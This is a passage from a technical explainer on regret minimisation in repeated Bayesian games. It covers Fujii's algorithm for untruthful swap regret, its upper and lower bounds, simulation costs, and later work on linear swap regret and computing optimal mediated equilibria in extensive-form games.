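| New plan | First type, red | First type, blue | Second type, red | Second type, blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
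| First type, red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First type, blue | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second type, red | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second type, blue | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row shows where the new probability comes from. The second type now wears red as often as the first type used to wear blue. Choosing ψ and φ at random corresponds to averaging such matrices. These averages form a convex set, which a short list of linear constraints describes.

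Before each round, the algorithm chooses a matrix Q from this set, favouring transformations that would have been profitable so far. It then finds a fixed point of Q, which is a plan x that Q leaves unchanged (Qx = x). For the matrix in the table, this is any plan in which the second type wears red as often as the first wears blue. A fixed point always exists, and standard eigenvector methods can find one.

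The chosen matrix leaves the plan unchanged, so the player would gain nothing by applying it. Untruthful swap regret therefore equals the ordinary regret from choosing these matrices instead of the best single matrix in hindsight. Gordon, Greenwald and Marks developed this reduction in 2008 for a general class of regrets.

In the third step, the algorithm divides the choice of a matrix into **separate small learning problems**. For each type, one learner chooses which type to act as. For each combination of true type, imitated type and original action, another learner chooses the replacement action. With 10 types and 5 actions, this takes 10 + 10 × 10 × 5 = 510 learners. Each assigns weights to its options, raises the weights of those that would have earned more, and uses the weights as probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities from the two kinds of learner gives the entries of Q.

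General-purpose methods could choose the matrix without the third step, but their regret bounds are worse. If all payoffs are between 0 and 1, Fujii's algorithm guarantees

R_i^T ≤ √(½ T ln m) + 6√(T k ln k) + 2k ln k

for a player with m types and k actions.

### How fast regret shrinks

Dividing the bound by T gives the most a player could gain on average by lying to the mediator who reproduces the record.

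| Types | Actions | 10,000 rounds | 1 million rounds | 100 million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.077 | 0.0077 | 0.00077 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.18 | 0.018 | 0.0018 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.19 | 0.019 | 0.0019 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.89 | 0.085 | 0.0085 |

Multiplying the number of types, m, by 100 hardly matters, because m appears only inside a logarithm. The number of actions matters much more. Halving the average regret takes about four times as many rounds.

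With 10 types and 5 actions, the bound falls to 0.01 after about 3.3 million rounds, or about 9,000 years for commuters who play once a day. Fujii suggests that such learning can explain why people reach equilibria without a central planner, but the bound is too weak to support this for a daily commute. Commuters may learn much faster than the worst case, but the theorem doesn't show that they do. The players must also see one another's complete plans, which real commuters don't.

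No algorithm can make regret grow more slowly against every sequence of payoffs. Ito proved in 2020 that swap regret must sometimes grow like √(T k ln k), and this applies here because a player may have only one type. Fujii proves that untruthful swap regret must also sometimes grow like √(T ln m), even with two actions, provided T is at least of order m² ln m.

In Fujii's construction, exactly one of the two actions has a payoff of 1 in each round. The construction must rule out a player who uses the same plan for every type, because such a player would gain nothing by copying one type's plan for another. If the player were sure to use very different plans for different types, the bound would be easy to prove, since one of those plans would by luck suit another type better than that type's own plan.

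For half the types, the rounds are divided into B blocks, where B is about log₂ m, and the rewarded action stays the same within each block. Every possible sequence of rewarded actions across the blocks belongs to one of these types. The first action is always rewarded for one type and the second for another, but the player can't identify either type before the last block. To avoid regret on these two, the player has to treat types differently as their histories diverge.

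For the other half of the types, a coin toss in each round decides which action is rewarded. By chance, one action is rewarded about √(T/B) more times than the other in each block. If the player always chose the right action for the first half of the types, one of those types would have a plan that chose the luckier action in every block. Copying that plan would gain about B × √(T/B) = √(TB), which is of order √(T ln m). Most of the proof deals with players who choose the right action only some of the time.

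The upper bound therefore has the right growth rate, but the lower bound's constant is only 2⁻²⁸, or about four billionths, so the actual regret could be much smaller than in the table. The lower bound also assumes that an adversary fixes the payoffs in advance. Players who all use the same learning method might do better, because each faces opponents who change their plans gradually.

### Simulating the players on a computer

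A computer can simulate the learning process without real players. Calculating u_i^t exactly requires going through every combination of the other players' types and actions, so Fujii estimates it from random samples. The simulation then finds an approximate communication equilibrium with high probability, in time polynomial in the number of players, types and actions and in 1/ε. It must be able to sample types from the prior and look up the payoffs for any types and actions.

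The result is a record of plans instead of a table of every type profile and action profile. When each player has two types and two actions and payoffs are exact, reaching an error of 0.01 takes about 590,000 rounds.

| Players | Probabilities in the full table | Probabilities in the record |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 1 million | About 12 million |
| 20 | About 1.1 trillion | About 24 million |

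With ten players, the full table is smaller than the record. Doubling the number of players to 20 makes the table about a million times larger but only doubles the size of the record.

### When players can read their whole strategy

To reach a strategic-form correlated equilibrium, players must have low regret against replacing one whole strategy with another. This covers players who learn something from seeing the actions recommended for all their types, not only their actual type. With m types and k actions, a player has k^m strategies. The direct method treats each one as a separate action, and Fujii's bound for it grows like √(T k^m ln k). With 10 types and 5 actions there are nearly 10 million strategies, so the method needs roughly 2 million times as many rounds as minimizing untruthful swap regret does. Each additional type multiplies the number of strategies by 5.

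Later work improves on this when a fixed error is acceptable. *Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) describes algorithms published in 2023 by Dagan and colleagues and by Peng and Rubinstein. These achieve an average swap regret of ε in about N^(1/ε) rounds, ignoring logarithms in the exponent, where N is the size of the player's decision problem. In a Bayesian game N is roughly the number of types times the number of actions, so the number of rounds is no longer exponential in the number of types. But halving the error roughly squares the number of rounds, instead of quadrupling it.

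The 2024 paper also covers the cases between the two kinds of regret. It lets a deviating player consult several mediators who all hold the same strategy. In a Bayesian game, consulting c mediators is equivalent to opening c envelopes, and reaching low regret takes about N^O(c)/ε² rounds. Setting c = 2 is enough to cover the guesser who opens both the halver's and the sorter's envelopes.

### Games with several moves

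Untruthful swap regret is a special case of linear swap regret, which Mansour and colleagues proposed in 2022 while studying how much a calculating opponent can gain from a player who learns. Linear swap regret compares the player's plan with every valid linear transformation of it. Fujii proves that the two kinds of regret are the same in a repeated Bayesian game, so the three-step algorithm also minimises linear swap regret.

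Linear-swap deviations and the deviations allowed in a communication equilibrium differ in extensive-form games, where players can move several times and learn new information along the way. Farina and Pipis's *Polynomial-Time Linear-Swap Regret Minimization in Imperfect-Information Sequential Games* (2023) gave the first efficient method for keeping linear swap regret low in these games. Zhang and colleagues then showed that the linear transformations correspond to a player who may ask the mediator any number of questions at any time, as long as the questions follow a possible course of the game. In an ordinary communication equilibrium, the player asks exactly one question at each decision. The extra freedom can be profitable because the player can ask for the advice meant for a second move before making the first. If the player has only one move, the timing gives no advantage and the two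 kinds of deviation are the same.

This interpretation also led to a faster algorithm. Each round of the earlier method took up to about d¹⁰ steps, where d is the size of the player's decision problem, and the new one takes about d^2.37. In tests on four games, each round ran between 35 and 442 times faster. In Sheriff of Nottingham, a bargaining game about smuggling, the new algorithm took two seconds to reach the accuracy the old one reached in six hours. Both methods assume that players never forget what they have seen or done, and both have a regret bound of order d²√T, so Fujii's specialised bound is much better in games with a single move.

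Farina and Pipis asked whether linear swap regret could grow as slowly as log T when every player uses a suitable algorithm, as a weaker kind of regret already can. If so, average regret would shrink almost in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T. Zhang and colleagues still listed this as an open problem.

### Finding the best equilibrium

Learning leads to some communication equilibrium, which may be far from the best one. *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* gives a method for finding the best one in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. It treats the mediator as an additional player whose decisions the computer chooses. An equilibrium only has to deter one player from deviating alone, so the method can leave out every situation in which two players have deviated, which keeps the game small enough to solve efficiently. The method assumes that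 the players and the mediator remember everything and that the players always know how many moves have been made.

Finding the best equilibrium is NP-hard for the usual versions of correlated equilibrium in these games, where the mediator passes no information between players. Zhang and Sandholm attribute the difference to the mediator's memory. Their model can represent several of these versions as a mediator who forgets what some players have reported when advising others, and this forgetting makes the best advice hard to compute. The calculation is easiest when players can't lie but may stay silent, because the linear program is then almost as small as the game tree.

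But the tree of a Bayesian game has an ending for every combination of types and actions. With 20 players who have two types and two actions each, the tree again has 1.1 trillion endings, so the method is practical only with few players. Learning works with many more, but it gives no control over which equilibrium the players reach.
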